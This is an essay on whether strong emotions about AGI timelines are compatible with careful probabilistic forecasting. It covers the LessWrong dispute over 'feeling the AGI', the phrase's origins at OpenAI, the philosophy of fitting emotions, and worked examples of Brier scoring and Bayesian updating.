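# Emotional engagement with AI timelines and careful probabilistic reasoning about them

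## The dispute over "feeling the AGI" and the terms it turns on

"Feeling the AGI" is an AI industry expression for taking the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously on an emotional level. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Some people who expect it within a few years describe awe, dread or excitement, and some of their critics take those feelings as a sign that the forecast came from intuition rather than careful reasoning. Others think a person can work out a date carefully and then find it frightening. Evidence comes from philosophy, probability theory, psychological experiments and the records of forecasters whose predictions can now be checked.

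A short exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, shows the disagreement plainly. In a thread titled *What is the best / most proper definition of "Feeling the AGI" there is?*, one commenter answered that it means getting caught up in an information cascade, in which people follow the visible choices of those before them. Such a person expects AGI soon for "vibes-based" reasons copied from the people around them. By this definition, someone who studies the evidence and builds a "gears-level" model, with working parts that others can inspect, is not "feeling the AGI", even if they arrive at an equally early date.

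A second commenter objected that they had both thought carefully about dates and felt the AGI, and saw no reason why one should exclude the other. This commenter added that reasonably concluding that many things will change greatly within a few years deserves a reaction. The first commenter replied that what counts is whether the forecast rests on a feeling, not whether emotion is present.

### Other senses, and where the phrase came from

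Elsewhere in the LessWrong thread, one commenter uses the phrase to mean having a remotely adequate picture of what AGI would do. In this sense, people feel the AGI if they imagine trillions of autonomous, entrepreneurial agents covering the planet with robot factories and solar cells, rather than a better chatbot and some lost jobs at call centres. Economists who expect AGI to add less than 50 percentage points to GDP growth fail this test, while plenty of people pass it and are still wrong about the consequences. The commenter calls it a low bar, but it assumes a contested view of economics. It also doesn't depend on when someone expects AGI or how they arrived at that date, so somebody who expects it in 2080 could easily pass.

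Another commenter thinks the phrase is about salience. Many people agree, when reminded, that transformative AI (AI whose effects would rival those of the agricultural or industrial revolution) is probably coming, but then write twenty-year plans that leave it out. People who feel the AGI keep it in mind without being reminded. Strong emotion may well help them do so, but this sense of the phrase doesn't require it. An actuary who calmly allows for AI in every long-range projection would qualify.

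The phrase came out of OpenAI, where Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, in Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* (2025), place the chants around the office, and Will Douglas Heaven, in *Are you feeling it?* (2025), places them at team meetings. All three writers are sceptics and present the chants as an example of mysticism or faith. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had run OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, left the company and ended a public thread with an appeal to its staff. "Learn to feel the AGI," Leike wrote (Fortune, 2024), and asked them to act with fitting gravity. This use is close to the salience sense, because Leike was asking for a change in conduct and gave no date.

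Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the words for something else. In a post of February 2025 that BGR quotes, Altman reported that trying the GPT-4.5 model had been more of a "feel the AGI" moment for testers than expected. Here the feeling is a reaction to a product in the hand. (Four weeks earlier Altman had told the same audience to cut its expectations a hundredfold.) The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote an essay about feeling the AGI that spring, and by February 2026 the phrase could carry a headline in The Atlantic, over Wong (2026), in *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*

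OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used "feel" differently in September 2026, at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman as calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then suggesting that it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. Here "feel" is a hedge that let Brockman announce AGI's arrival without naming the threshold that AI had crossed.

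Some related labels don't have this ambiguity. In *The Three AI Pills*, Zvi Mowshowitz sorts people into "AI pilled", "AGI pilled" and "ASI pilled" (the last for superintelligence) only by what they expect AI to be able to do, regardless of how they feel.

### What remains without the phrase

We can test how much of a dispute is verbal by asking both parties to restate their points without the disputed words. Without "feeling the AGI", the first commenter's point is that some people expect AGI soon because those around them do, and have not examined the evidence. The second commenter's point is that a person can examine the evidence and also react emotionally to the result. Both points can be true, and the first commenter comes close to conceding this in their reply by dropping emotion as the criterion.

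The ban also exposes a shift in the first commenter's position. The opening definition was about copying other people, but the reply was about relying on a feeling. These are different faults, since someone can copy a consensus date without feeling anything, or reach a date through private dread without copying anyone. Neither definition establishes how many people with early dates commit either fault, which has to be investigated empirically.

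What survives is a set of questions that no choice of definition will settle:

- Can the same person have a strong emotion about AGI and a careful estimate of when it will arrive?
- Does the emotion move the estimate?
- If it does, is the estimate less accurate as a result?
- May an onlooker who sees the emotion infer that the reasoning was poor?

Many arguments about AI forecasts conflate the claims that emotion shifts forecasts, that it makes them worse, and that it shows whose forecasts to ignore. Emotion could shift a forecast and improve it. Even if emotion made forecasts worse on average, it could still be a poor guide to whose forecast to ignore.

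The second commenter seems to combine the feeling with careful thinking, though the only evidence that the thinking was careful is the commenter's own word. *AI's Reluctant Believer*, a podcast interview, introduces the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang as someone who felt the wave of AI crash over him after working in the field for five years. If the feeling can come years after the technical knowledge, the two are at least separable. Whether the feeling is appropriate is another question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, holds that an emotion can be as rational as the belief that gives rise to it.

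### What a timeline is a forecast of

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI of a stated capability will arrive. In conversation people shorten it to a single date, which leaves out much of the information. Suppose two people both say "2032", meaning that they see even odds of AGI by the end of that year, but one gives it a 5% chance by the end of 2028 and the other 30%. Each of these figures is a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. (A rough way to elicit one is to ask what the person would pay for a ticket worth $100 if the claim proves true; $30 suggests 30%.) These two people should make very different plans for the next two years, even though they give the same date. A period of fear could move someone from the first distribution to the second without changing that date, so a survey that asked only for the date would miss the shift.

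The capability that counts as AGI matters just as much, and people often don't state it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans. According to Tech Policy Press, a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used $100 billion in profit as the threshold. Jasmine Sun, in *agi (disambiguation)*, traces the term to the early 2000s, when Ben Goertzel's version required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control. A 2024 Google DeepMind paper dropped the autonomy requirement. Sun concludes that AGI works better as a sign of shared belief than as a technical milestone, and describes what the believers share as "a feeling of existential weight".

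Because people set different thresholds for AGI, it can be declared achieved more than once. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did so in March 2026 and again in September, according to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*. At the start of that year, Ajeya Cotra had denied in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AGI already existed and asked for clearer milestones. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains that the best current systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

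Two people can look at the same systems, expect the same progress, and still name dates decades apart because they define AGI differently. *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* notes that the heads of the leading AI companies had fairly similar forecasts less than two years earlier and now disagree widely. Some of that spread may reflect real disagreement about the pace of progress, but some surely comes from different definitions. Anyone who wants to attribute the spread to hope or fear has to account for those definitions first.

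### Feelings and their sources

Psychologists use *affect* for any feeling, from a faint sense of good or bad to a full emotion, and they distinguish feelings by their source. An integral emotion comes from the matter being judged, as when thinking about AGI frightens the person estimating when it will arrive. An incidental emotion comes from something else, as when a forecaster fills in a survey while angry about a quarrel at home.

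Incidental emotion seems only to contaminate a forecast, since a quarrel at home is not evidence about AI. Integral emotion is harder to assess. Dread of mass unemployment is about AGI, but it concerns how bad the arrival would be, which is ordinarily no evidence of when it will happen. A tester who expects a model to fail at a task and is astonished to see it succeed, however, has learned something about the state of the technology, and the astonishment reflects that. Both feelings are integral, but only the astonishment is an obvious reason to revise the forecast. "Basing a timeline on a feeling" covers both, which is one reason to be careful with the first commenter's test.

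The affect heuristic and desirability bias are two ways feelings can influence a judgement. The affect heuristic is judging a thing's risks and benefits by how good or bad it feels. Desirability bias is rating an outcome more probable because one wants it. This bias can shift AGI forecasts in either direction. An investor who hopes for AGI may predict an earlier date, and an illustrator who hopes to keep a career may predict a later one. People who aren't excited about AGI can also forecast from a feeling, for example by placing it in the next century because they find the whole subject faintly ridiculous.

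### What it would mean for emotion to make a forecast worse

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the things to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. The Brier score is a broader measure of accuracy. For each forecast, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the difference. The score is the average over all N forecasts:

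Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a person who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast the same twenty AI milestones, and ten of the twenty happen. Ana says 50% every time. Half the milestones happen, so Ana is perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0.25. Ben sorts the list. Ben gives 90% to ten milestones, of which nine happen, and 10% to the other ten, of which one happens. Ben is perfectly calibrated too. But eighteen of Ben's forecasts are off by 0.1 and two are off by 0.9, which gives

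(18 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.09.

Ana's forecasts are well calibrated but nearly useless, because they don't indicate which milestones to expect. They lack what statisticians call *resolution*, which measures how far the frequencies within a forecaster's groups depart from the overall frequency. Ben's resolution is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus a term that depends only on how often the events happen, here 0.25. Ana's score is therefore 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and Ben's is 0 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09. Anyone who knows the overall frequency can achieve good calibration by repeating it, but good resolution requires knowledge of the subject.

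If excitement adds ten percentage points to each of Ben's forecasts, so that 90% becomes 100% and 10% becomes 20%, his score worsens from 0.09 to 0.10. Emotion has changed all twenty forecasts, but Ben is still far more accurate than the calm Ana. If he had started ten points too low, at 80% and 0%, the same excitement would have improved his score from 0.10 to 0.09. Evidence that emotion shifts estimates therefore doesn't show that it makes them less accurate, which can only be determined by comparing the estimates with outcomes.

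Researchers can only measure calibration over many forecasts, and AGI, on any fixed definition, arrives at most once. A person who gave it a 10% chance of arriving by some year has not made a mistake if it arrives by then. Researchers can score the same person on smaller questions that are settled often, such as benchmark results or company revenues, but those questions may arouse much less feeling than the end of human work does. And if the forecaster hasn't said what would count as AGI, nobody can score the forecast at all.

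### Judging the reasoning by the emotion

Onlookers seldom wait for forecasts to be scored before passing judgment. Lindsay (2025) opens *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* by observing that excitement about AGI is white hot and that this is grounds for suspicion. Heaven goes further and compares AGI to a conspiracy theory whose adherents have an unshakeable faith that something huge is about to happen.

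Visible emotion is evidence of careless reasoning only if careless forecasters show it more often than careful ones do, and neither writer makes that comparison. If the evidence pointed to AGI within a few years, careful people would reach that conclusion too, and many of them would presumably be excited or afraid. Their emotion would then do little to distinguish them from people who had copied the date from a friend. Lindsay is admittedly criticizing a climate of opinion, where copying is a plausible explanation for people's timelines. Lindsay also objects that definitions of AGI vary widely, which is a good objection whether or not the people involved are emotional.

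Executives' financial interests are also a better reason than their excitement to doubt their claims that AGI has arrived. NDTV points out that OpenAI raised capital in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion and Anthropic in May at $965 billion, and argues that investors at such prices are paying for the promise of AGI. Executives at these companies therefore have a motive to make that claim whether or not they are excited.

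Emotion can mislead an onlooker about what a person believes, as well as about how well they reasoned. Sun reports small surges of awe whenever ChatGPT identifies a bird from a photograph or a driverless car turns its own wheel. But Sun declines to be called a believer, and expects AI to arrive unevenly, with no single day on which the world changes. An onlooker who inferred from the awe that Sun had a short timeline would have been mistaken.

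## Philosophical arguments about whether a forecast can warrant an emotion

In the LessWrong exchange, the second commenter thought that expecting great changes within a few years deserves a reaction. Yudkowsky had defended a general version of this view in *Feeling Rational*, an essay of April 2007. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Emotions arise from beliefs about the world. Someone who believes that a dead brother has turned up alive is happy, and on waking to find it was a dream, is sad.
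2. An emotion is rational if it rests on correct beliefs, or on thinking that tends to produce correct beliefs. The sadness on waking passes this test and the happiness in the dream fails it.
3. Calm is an emotional state too, so it has to pass the same test. If a hot iron is approaching your face and you think it is cool, your calm is a mistake.

The "or" in the second step matters for AGI. Suppose someone has good grounds for a 20% chance of AGI within five years and feels frightened, but AGI doesn't arrive in that time. We can't tell from that outcome whether the 20% was correct. But if fear is rational when it rests on sound thinking, this fear was rational, and the outcome doesn't change that. Yudkowsky leans toward this view, and objects more to habits of thought that produce mistakes than to mistaken beliefs themselves.

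Under the third step, someone who feels nothing about AGI and has never looked at the evidence gets no credit for composure, although calm people often do. Yudkowsky adds that people sometimes deny facts to escape a strong feeling, so learning to face facts can make feelings stronger.

Yudkowsky holds that emotions can follow from beliefs but shouldn't influence them. If you believe a goblin has tied your shoelaces together, you may be furious or serene about it, but your mood shouldn't change whether you expect to find them tied. The summary in LessWrong's later rerun of *Feeling Rational* limits this rule to events that your emotions don't affect. AGI partly does depend on emotions, if enough people share them, because excited investors pay for data centres and frightened voters can block them. But this exception makes little difference to an individual forecaster, who needs to estimate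 how much other people's excitement will speed up AGI and can do so in any mood.

Yudkowsky also suspects that people who contrast emotion with rationality are really contrasting quick, perceptual judgement with slow deliberation. The two contrasts are different, since a person can build a careful model while terrified. His suspicion fits the first LessWrong commenter rather well, because they complained about how people arrive at a date.

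### Objections to "Feeling Rational"

Emotions depend on what we want as well as what we believe. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the brother might be an escaped serial killer, in which case news of his survival would be less welcome. Two people with the same 20% credence may feel differently, one dread and the other delight, and both feelings can pass Yudkowsky's test. An emotion is therefore a poor guide to the credence behind it, though this doesn't refute the argument.

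A more basic complaint is that "rational" is the wrong word for a feeling. Another commenter observed that if a false belief leads me to turn the wrong knob and hot water comes out, nobody would call the hot water irrational. Yudkowsky had found no theorem of probability theory proving that a rational person should appear expressionless. *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational*, a later reply to the essay, argues that no theorem proves that anyone should feel sad when their prospects get worse, either. It concludes that we can assess emotions only by whether they help. Sadness about a high "P(doom)" (a person's credence that AI will end in catastrophe) may make people less productive at preventing it, and may tempt them to talk themselves into a lower figure.

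Commenters on the reply thought the two sides mostly disagreed about a label. One also pointed out that people who avoid thinking about their P(doom), because they don't want to be sad, end up working on things that don't reduce it. That seems right, and it complicates the reply's example, because the wish to avoid sadness can tempt people to deceive themselves just as sadness can.

The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He agreed that strong emotions can be very appropriate, but saw wisdom in the usual expectation that stronger emotions bring more bias, so we need better cues for telling which emotions are more biased. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't resolve this objection, because it concerns what would make an emotion rational, not how people usually behave. Even if he is right, most frightened forecasters could be badly biased.

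Another commenter in effect proposed the kind of cue Hanson wanted, saying that emotion and logic can go together as long as the emotion isn't "territorial attachment to an idea". By that standard, dread of unemployment from AGI would be less worrying than pride in having published a date for its arrival. The suggestion is plausible, but the commenter supported it only with an impression.

Another critic cited neuroscience, including Antonio Damasio's work on patients with brain damage, to argue that people can't form judgements without emotional responses. Yudkowsky replied that emotion may help us perceive what is true, but that its role in motivating us should not affect what we believe, even if a single emotion plays both roles. On this view, a tester's astonishment at a new model may bear on the forecast, but the tester's hope for AGI should not. The distinction gives the tester a standard,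 but no way to tell how much of the revision to the forecast came from hope.

### Fitting emotions and useful ones

*Feeling (instrumentally) Rational* offers two ways to assess emotions: as if they were beliefs, or as tools. Philosophers of emotion generally recognize a third, which they call *fittingness*. An emotion fits its object if the object has the feature that the emotion presents it as having. Fear fits a boar that is about to charge, and envy fits a rival's promotion, but not if the promotion is only a false rumour.

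Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), warned against inferring that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be morally wrong to feel it. D'Arms gave examples in an interview with Scarantino, *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science* (2016). Loyalty may forbid you to laugh at a cruel joke about a friend, but the joke may still be funny. If you have to clean a soldier's disfiguring wound, it would be kinder not to feel disgust, but the wound is still disgusting.

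People commit the same fallacy about AI if they argue that there is nothing to fear because panic would harm society, or that fear is fitting because frightened voters would demand better laws. Both arguments rely on the effects of fear, which have no bearing on whether AGI is dangerous.

Fear can be fitting and still do no good. In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, the philosopher James Fritz describes someone whose loved one has just come out of surgery, either healthy or irreparably harmed, with equal odds. The news will arrive in five minutes. Anxiety is fitting, but it can't change the outcome. Fear can also help without being fitting. A student who wrongly thinks that AGI is months away may finish a neglected thesis out of terror, and later be glad of it.

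Fritz thinks the conflict between fit and usefulness is nearly inescapable for anxiety. On what Fritz calls the Simple View, anxiety fits any outcome that is bad and that our evidence leaves unsettled. Enormously many outcomes qualify, including cancer, war, identity theft and car accidents. Fritz then argues that we are required, not merely permitted, to feel fitting anxiety. If someone first learns of a significant chance of ecological disaster and feels only the twinge they would feel on seeing that a niece might stub her toe, that reaction is too weak. Feeling nothing would hardly be better. We therefore always feel less anxiety than is fitting, and feeling all of it would ruin our lives.

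The last step is hard to accept. Everyone constantly violates this standard, mostly by not thinking about dangers such as car accidents, so it looks more like an ideal than a demand. But this objection doesn't rule out a weaker claim, that people who attend to a serious danger and believe in it can feel too little as well as too much. The weaker claim is enough to support Yudkowsky's point about calm. It also allows that a sensible person could give AGI a high probability, know that more fear would be fitting, and still sleep normally.

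How useful worry is depends partly on what the person can change. Fritz notes that someone anxious about a stock market crash can't prevent one, but can diversify their investments. Similarly, most people can't change when AGI arrives, but they can reconsider a career plan or a mortgage. A period of worry may get them to do that, but worrying further afterward mostly just causes distress.

### How much fear or hope fits a 20% chance

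Suppose Carla gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. Whether fear or hope fits this forecast depends on what she expects AGI to do. If she thinks AGI, once it arrives, has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of making life much better, then she sees a 2% chance that it arrives within five years and causes a disaster (0.2 × 0.1) and a 12% chance that it arrives in that time and makes life much better (0.2 × 0.6). Fear can fit the possible disaster and hope the possible improvement, so she can consistently feel both.

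Even a small probability of harm can make fear or anxiety fitting. Fritz imagines that someone has entered you in a lottery against your will. You have a one in a thousand chance of losing, and if you lose, you forfeit your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Some anxiety is surely fitting, and Fritz thinks some would still be fitting at one in a hundred thousand. Carla's disaster is twenty times as likely as losing Fritz's original lottery, and presumably much worse, so on these numbers some fear is fitting.

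How much fear is fitting is a harder question. D'Arms and Jacobson distinguish an emotion's "shape", whether it is the right sort of response, from its "size", whether it is too strong or too weak. Multiplying the probability of the harm by its badness is an obvious way to get the size, but the result can be more fear than anyone can feel. Suppose that the lottery merits one twinge of anxiety, and that Carla's disaster would harm a billion people as badly as the lottery harms its loser. By this method, Carla's disaster merits twenty billion twinges, and it isn't clear that anyone who felt less would be making a mistake.

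In the interview with Scarantino, D'Arms argues that the probability and severity of a harm don't settle whether it merits fear. Parents may agree on how likely children are to get concussion from heading a football, and on how bad concussion is, and still disagree about whether heading is dangerous. He thinks they disagree about what merits fear. There is no sharp answer to how likely, how bad, or how soon a harm must be to count as a danger, and the question makes little sense apart from creatures who feel fear. A rational but emotionless alien would have no use for the category of danger, because it would adjust its actions smoothly to the expected value of each option.

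Carla might therefore be able to use a formula to calculate how much to spend on insurance against the disaster, but not how frightened to be. One could reject D'Arms's account and define danger without mentioning fear, but the threshold for danger would then need another basis, and probability theory doesn't provide one.

Fear also doesn't have to grow steadily with probability. Blatter (2025) suggests in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* that dread or despair fits better than fear when a future harm is certain, but allows that this is controversial. The probability threshold for hope may be very low. Fritz cites Benton's principle that people may hope for anything that has some chance of happening and some chance of not happening. By that principle, Carla may hope for the good outcome at 12% or at 1%, but the principle doesn't cover how strongly she should hope.

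The strength of an emotion has several parts. In *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, Mason describes Tony, whose fear accurately represents something as mildly dangerous, but who overreacts with intense, exclusive attention and a very strong urge to get away. Someone with a sound 20% credence could do the same by reading about nothing but AI for a month, so an excessive emotion doesn't prove that the forecast is excessive. Mason also allows that a range of strengths may often be proportional to the same object. If so, mild worry and considerable dread might both fit Carla's 2%, and an onlooker could fault only the extremes.

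The kind of probability that the 20% represents also matters. Blatter imagines an investor whose phone dies just as a broker calls to say that the market has crashed. The investor's money is already either lost or safe, so no objective chance of losing it remains, yet the fear seems perfectly reasonable. AGI may be partly similar. There could already be a fact, not yet known to anyone, about whether today's methods can reach it. Carla's 20% would then partly measure her ignorance.

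Blatter separates fear that *fits*, because there is a danger, from fear that is *warranted*, because the person has good grounds for it. Someone who reasonably but falsely believes they have won the lottery has warranted joy that doesn't fit. On the usual view, fear is warranted only if you are justified in thinking that it fits. The investor's case is a problem for this view. The investor knows that no objective chance of loss is left, so on an objective reading of danger the fear can't fit, and the usual view implies that it isn't warranted either. Blatter gives up that definition of warrant and explains fit in terms of warrant instead. This helps forecasters, who never have more than good grounds to go on.

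### Emotions as claims

*Generalized Hangriness* (johnswentworth, 2025), by John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, offers a method for deciding what to make of an emotion such as fear. People who are "hangry", or angry because they are hungry, feel that everyone around them is being stupid or inconsiderate. After they eat, their grievances seem much weaker. The anger carried a largely false claim about other people, but it was still informative because it came from a need for food.

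Wentworth extends this to emotions in general. An emotion carries a claim that can be true or false, and the emotion may be informative even when the claim is false. Wentworth suggests setting the claim aside for a moment and asking what the emotion is evidence of. He describes being furious after three hours with badly documented software. Most such software is in fact bad, but his anger was unusually strong because he was tired.

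Suppose someone spends an evening with a new model and comes away feeling that everything will be different by next year. They should check that claim like any other, against what the model can and can't do. They should also ask where the feeling came from, since it might come from the model's performance or from lack of sleep. Wentworth reports that tracing a feeling to its source very often leads to a fear, frequently of social disapproval. If that fear is behind a person's sense that AGI must be close, they may be part of an information cascade, where a late date feels wrong to them because their friends would think less of them for believing it.

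Several of the dozens of replies to the post bear on forecasting. A commenter, Elizabeth, warned that when people get angry because they are hungry, their anger is disproportionate but its targets aren't random. She advised people who suppress negative emotions to notice what upsets them when they are hungry, because it probably bothers them the rest of the time too. A forecaster who habitually dismisses worry could use Wentworth's method as another way to explain it away.

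StartAtTheEnd objected that the post mostly deals with negative emotions, although positive ones also mislead, and doubted that rationalists would give up happiness just because it was mistaken. Said Achmiz agreed that positive emotions mislead and thought people should correct them, for example when they anticipate success but are almost certain to fail. This matters for AGI because hope can be more comfortable than fear, so people have less reason to look for its source.

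StartAtTheEnd also pointed out that beliefs change emotions, which in turn change how people read the next piece of evidence. This is a problem for Wentworth's method, since the person checking a claim may still be in the mood that produced it. When the mood comes from hunger, eating lunch fixes it. Dread about AGI has no equally quick remedy, although showing the forecast to somebody in a different mood might help.

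Other commenters doubted that emotions carry claims. Fiora Sunshine thought it clearer to say that emotions make *people* claim irrational things. Kaj_Sotala disagreed, citing the experience of feeling the pull of an emotional claim while recognizing that it was wrong and making an effort not to act on it. NoNamesAreReal argued that a cry of anger is neither true nor false, and that only descriptions of the anger's target or cause can be. Who is right seems to matter little for forecasting, because on every view the person ends up with a statement to check.

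Thane Ruthenis prefers to think of emotions as something like sense organs, which are useful but prone to illusions. Staring at a bright lamp leaves an afterimage, which you can allow for once you know how eyes work. The comparison is helpful, but we know much more about how eyes go wrong than about how awe at AI does. Few people have felt awe at enough AI systems, and then recorded what those systems turned out to do, to know how far to trust the feeling.

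### Feelings that don't follow belief

Yudkowsky's first step, that emotions arise from beliefs, has exceptions. Tamar Gendler, in *Alief and Belief* (2008), discusses visitors who walk out on a glass platform above the Grand Canyon. They wouldn't step onto it unless they believed it would hold them, but they tremble anyway. Gendler calls the automatic response an *alief*, a cluster of associated impressions, feelings and urges that can persist when the person believes the opposite. Milona (2021) reports a similar observation from the literature on emotion, that fearing something we judge harmless is more like seeing a visual illusion we know to be one than like making two contradictory judgements.

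Aliefs about AGI could differ from beliefs in either direction. Someone may believe that AGI is likely within ten years yet respond to daily life as though nothing will ever change, much like the people whose twenty-year plans leave AI out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this kind of gap between what people feel and what they believe. Another person may give AGI a 3% chance and still lie awake worrying about it.

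The person lying awake is a counterexample to the idea that strong emotion must change a person's estimate, because their forecast is still 3%. But aliefs also weaken Yudkowsky's case a little. If some fear didn't come from a belief, improving the belief may not change the fear, so a person can't count on good reasoning to make their feelings match their beliefs.

In *Emotional Insight* (2013), Michael Brady gives emotion a more constructive role. Brady argues that an emotion captures our attention and keeps it on its object, which prompts us to look for reasons that bear on whether the emotion is accurate. If a noise downstairs at night frightens you, the fear makes you listen harder. The fear is valuable because it prompts you to look for evidence of a burglar, even though it isn't good evidence itself. Fritz, drawing on work by Kurth, likewise describes anxious people as disposed to gather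 information, reflect and deliberate.

This suggests a legitimate way for a feeling to lead to a timeline. A person watches a demonstration, feels alarmed, spends three months studying the evidence and arrives at a probability distribution. Alarm prompted the forecast, but the forecast rests on the evidence, a distinction the first LessWrong commenter's test could allow for. Someone who finds the whole subject ridiculous has no such prompt to investigate, and so may never correct a mistaken view.

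However, the fear that prompts someone to look for evidence can also bias the search. A frightened listener may hear footsteps in every creak, and a frightened forecaster may look only for signs that AGI is near.

### Whether a risk is acceptable

Some philosophers give emotion a larger role in judging whether a risk is acceptable. Sabine Roeser, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018) and elsewhere that we can't judge this well without emotions such as sympathy, indignation and a sense of responsibility. In her view, these emotions draw attention to moral features of a risk that a total of expected deaths leaves out, such as whether the people exposed to the risk agreed to it and whether they are the ones who will benefit.

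The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is much more suspicious of emotion. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that when a possible outcome is vivid and terrible, people tend to focus on how bad it would be and neglect how unlikely it is. Governments that respond to public fear may then spend heavily on small risks while ignoring larger ones. To correct for this, Sunstein recommends cost-benefit analysis, which estimates the likely gains and losses from each policy on a common scale.

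To weigh Carla's 2% chance of disaster against the 12% chance of much better lives, an analyst like Sunstein would want to know how bad the disaster would be, how much better the lives would be, and what it would cost to reduce the danger. Roeser would also want to know who decided to take the gamble and who would be harmed if it went wrong. A person may feel indignant that a handful of companies are imposing even a 2% risk on everyone else. That indignation might be fitting, and a calculation that left out the reasons for it would be incomplete. But Sunstein also has a point, because people may be just as indignant about a one-in-a-million risk. The two positions are partly compatible, because emotion can draw attention to a consideration and analysis can then keep that consideration from crowding out the others.

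Both positions concern whether a risk is acceptable, not how probable it is. Two people can agree that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, yet one may find the risk intolerable while the other thinks it well worth taking. If Roeser is right, their emotions may help them work out who is correct, but wouldn't give either of them a reason to change the 20%. In practice people do infer "this is likely" from "this is intolerable", but Roeser's argument doesn't justify that inference. Sunstein's complaint is mostly that frightened people ignore a probability, which they can do even when the figure is sound.

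### Possibility and frequency

One coherent case is enough to show that strong emotion and careful estimation can coexist, and Carla provides it. She can hold a well-founded credence and feel a fear that fits it without letting the fear change her estimate. None of the objections to Yudkowsky rules her out. How many real forecasters resemble her, and whether reflection would help the others, are empirical questions.

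In the interview with Scarantino, D'Arms distinguishes regulating an emotion because it is unpleasant or inconvenient from regulating it because it doesn't fit. D'Arms thinks it is an open question how far people can shape their fear to respond to what they think about dangers. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and collaborators have been pessimistic that thinking can unseat emotional tendencies, but D'Arms considers their evidence very limited and would like to see more experiments.

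## What probability theory allows a feeling to do to a forecast

Yudkowsky held that your mood shouldn't change whether you expect to find your shoelaces tied together. Probability theory supports him for most moods, but a feeling is evidence that your laces are tied together if you are more likely to have it when they are than when they aren't. The same condition applies to feelings about AGI and limits how far they may change a timeline forecast.

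### When a feeling is evidence

Suppose Dan gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. He then spends an afternoon with a new model and comes away excited. (Dan and his numbers are imaginary, like the other people and numbers below unless they have a source.) To decide whether the excitement should move his forecast, Dan needs two probabilities: how likely he was to get this excited if AGI is coming by 2030, and how likely if it isn't. Say these are 60% and 50%. Dividing one by the other gives a *likelihood ratio* of 1.2. Bayes' theorem then tells Dan to multiply his odds by that ratio:

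odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A 30% credence means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.2 gives odds of 0.51, which is a probability of 0.51 / 1.51, or about 34%.

The excitement should therefore move Dan's forecast by only about four percentage points, even if it keeps him awake all night. A stronger feeling justifies a bigger change only if strong feelings distinguish the two kinds of world better than mild ones do. If Dan gets just as excited about every new model, the ratio is 1 and his forecast should stay at 30%. The ratio is also 1 for anger about a quarrel at home.

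If excitement counts in favour of an early date, its absence has to count against one. With Dan's numbers, an afternoon that doesn't excite him has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 and should lower his forecast to about 26%. Someone who revises upward after exciting afternoons but ignores the dull ones will drift toward early dates whatever the evidence is.

Relief can also be much stronger than the evidence warrants. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares two theories about Vladimir Putin. Under one, each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, and under the other the chance is zero. A person who starts with even odds and sees three new weapons pass without a strike should still give the dangerous theory a 48.5% probability. Similarly, someone who feared that new AI models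 would cause a disaster may feel much better after three quiet launches, although those launches are only weak evidence that the risk is zero rather than small.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Dan also has to judge the ratio *given what he has already counted*. Suppose he got excited because the model finished a difficult engineering project in a demonstration, and he thinks such a success is three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. His odds rise from 0.43 to 1.29, and his forecast from 30% to 56%.

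Now suppose Dan notices how excited he is and treats the excitement as another sign of the same strength. Multiplying by three again takes him to 79%. But the demonstration caused the excitement. Once he has taken the demonstration into account, the ratio he needs is

P(excitement | demonstration, AGI by 2030) / P(excitement | demonstration, no AGI by 2030).

If anyone who saw the demonstration would have been equally excited in either world, this ratio is 1 and Dan should stay at 56%. The other 23 points come from counting the demonstration twice, once as evidence in itself and again through the excitement it caused.

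Few people would make this mistake in a written calculation. It is easier to make over a few weeks, when someone revises a forecast on the evening of a demonstration and revises it again after remembering how shaken they were. It is easier still when friends react to the same event. If ten of Dan's friends watched the demonstration and he treats each friend's excitement as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, his forecast will rise from 56% to 89%. This is one way an information cascade can produce great confidence from a single event.

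A feeling sometimes contains evidence that the forecaster hasn't yet counted. A tester who uses a model for six hours may notice hundreds of details and write down three, and their astonishment may partly reflect the rest. In that case, the likelihood ratio for the astonishment is still above 1 after they have counted the three. If they later go through the transcripts and count the other details too, the astonishment adds less and less.

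The weak point is that Dan made up his 60% and 50%. An excited person may easily overestimate how strong their excitement is as evidence, and the formula can't correct a bad ratio.

### Carlsmith on the head and the gut

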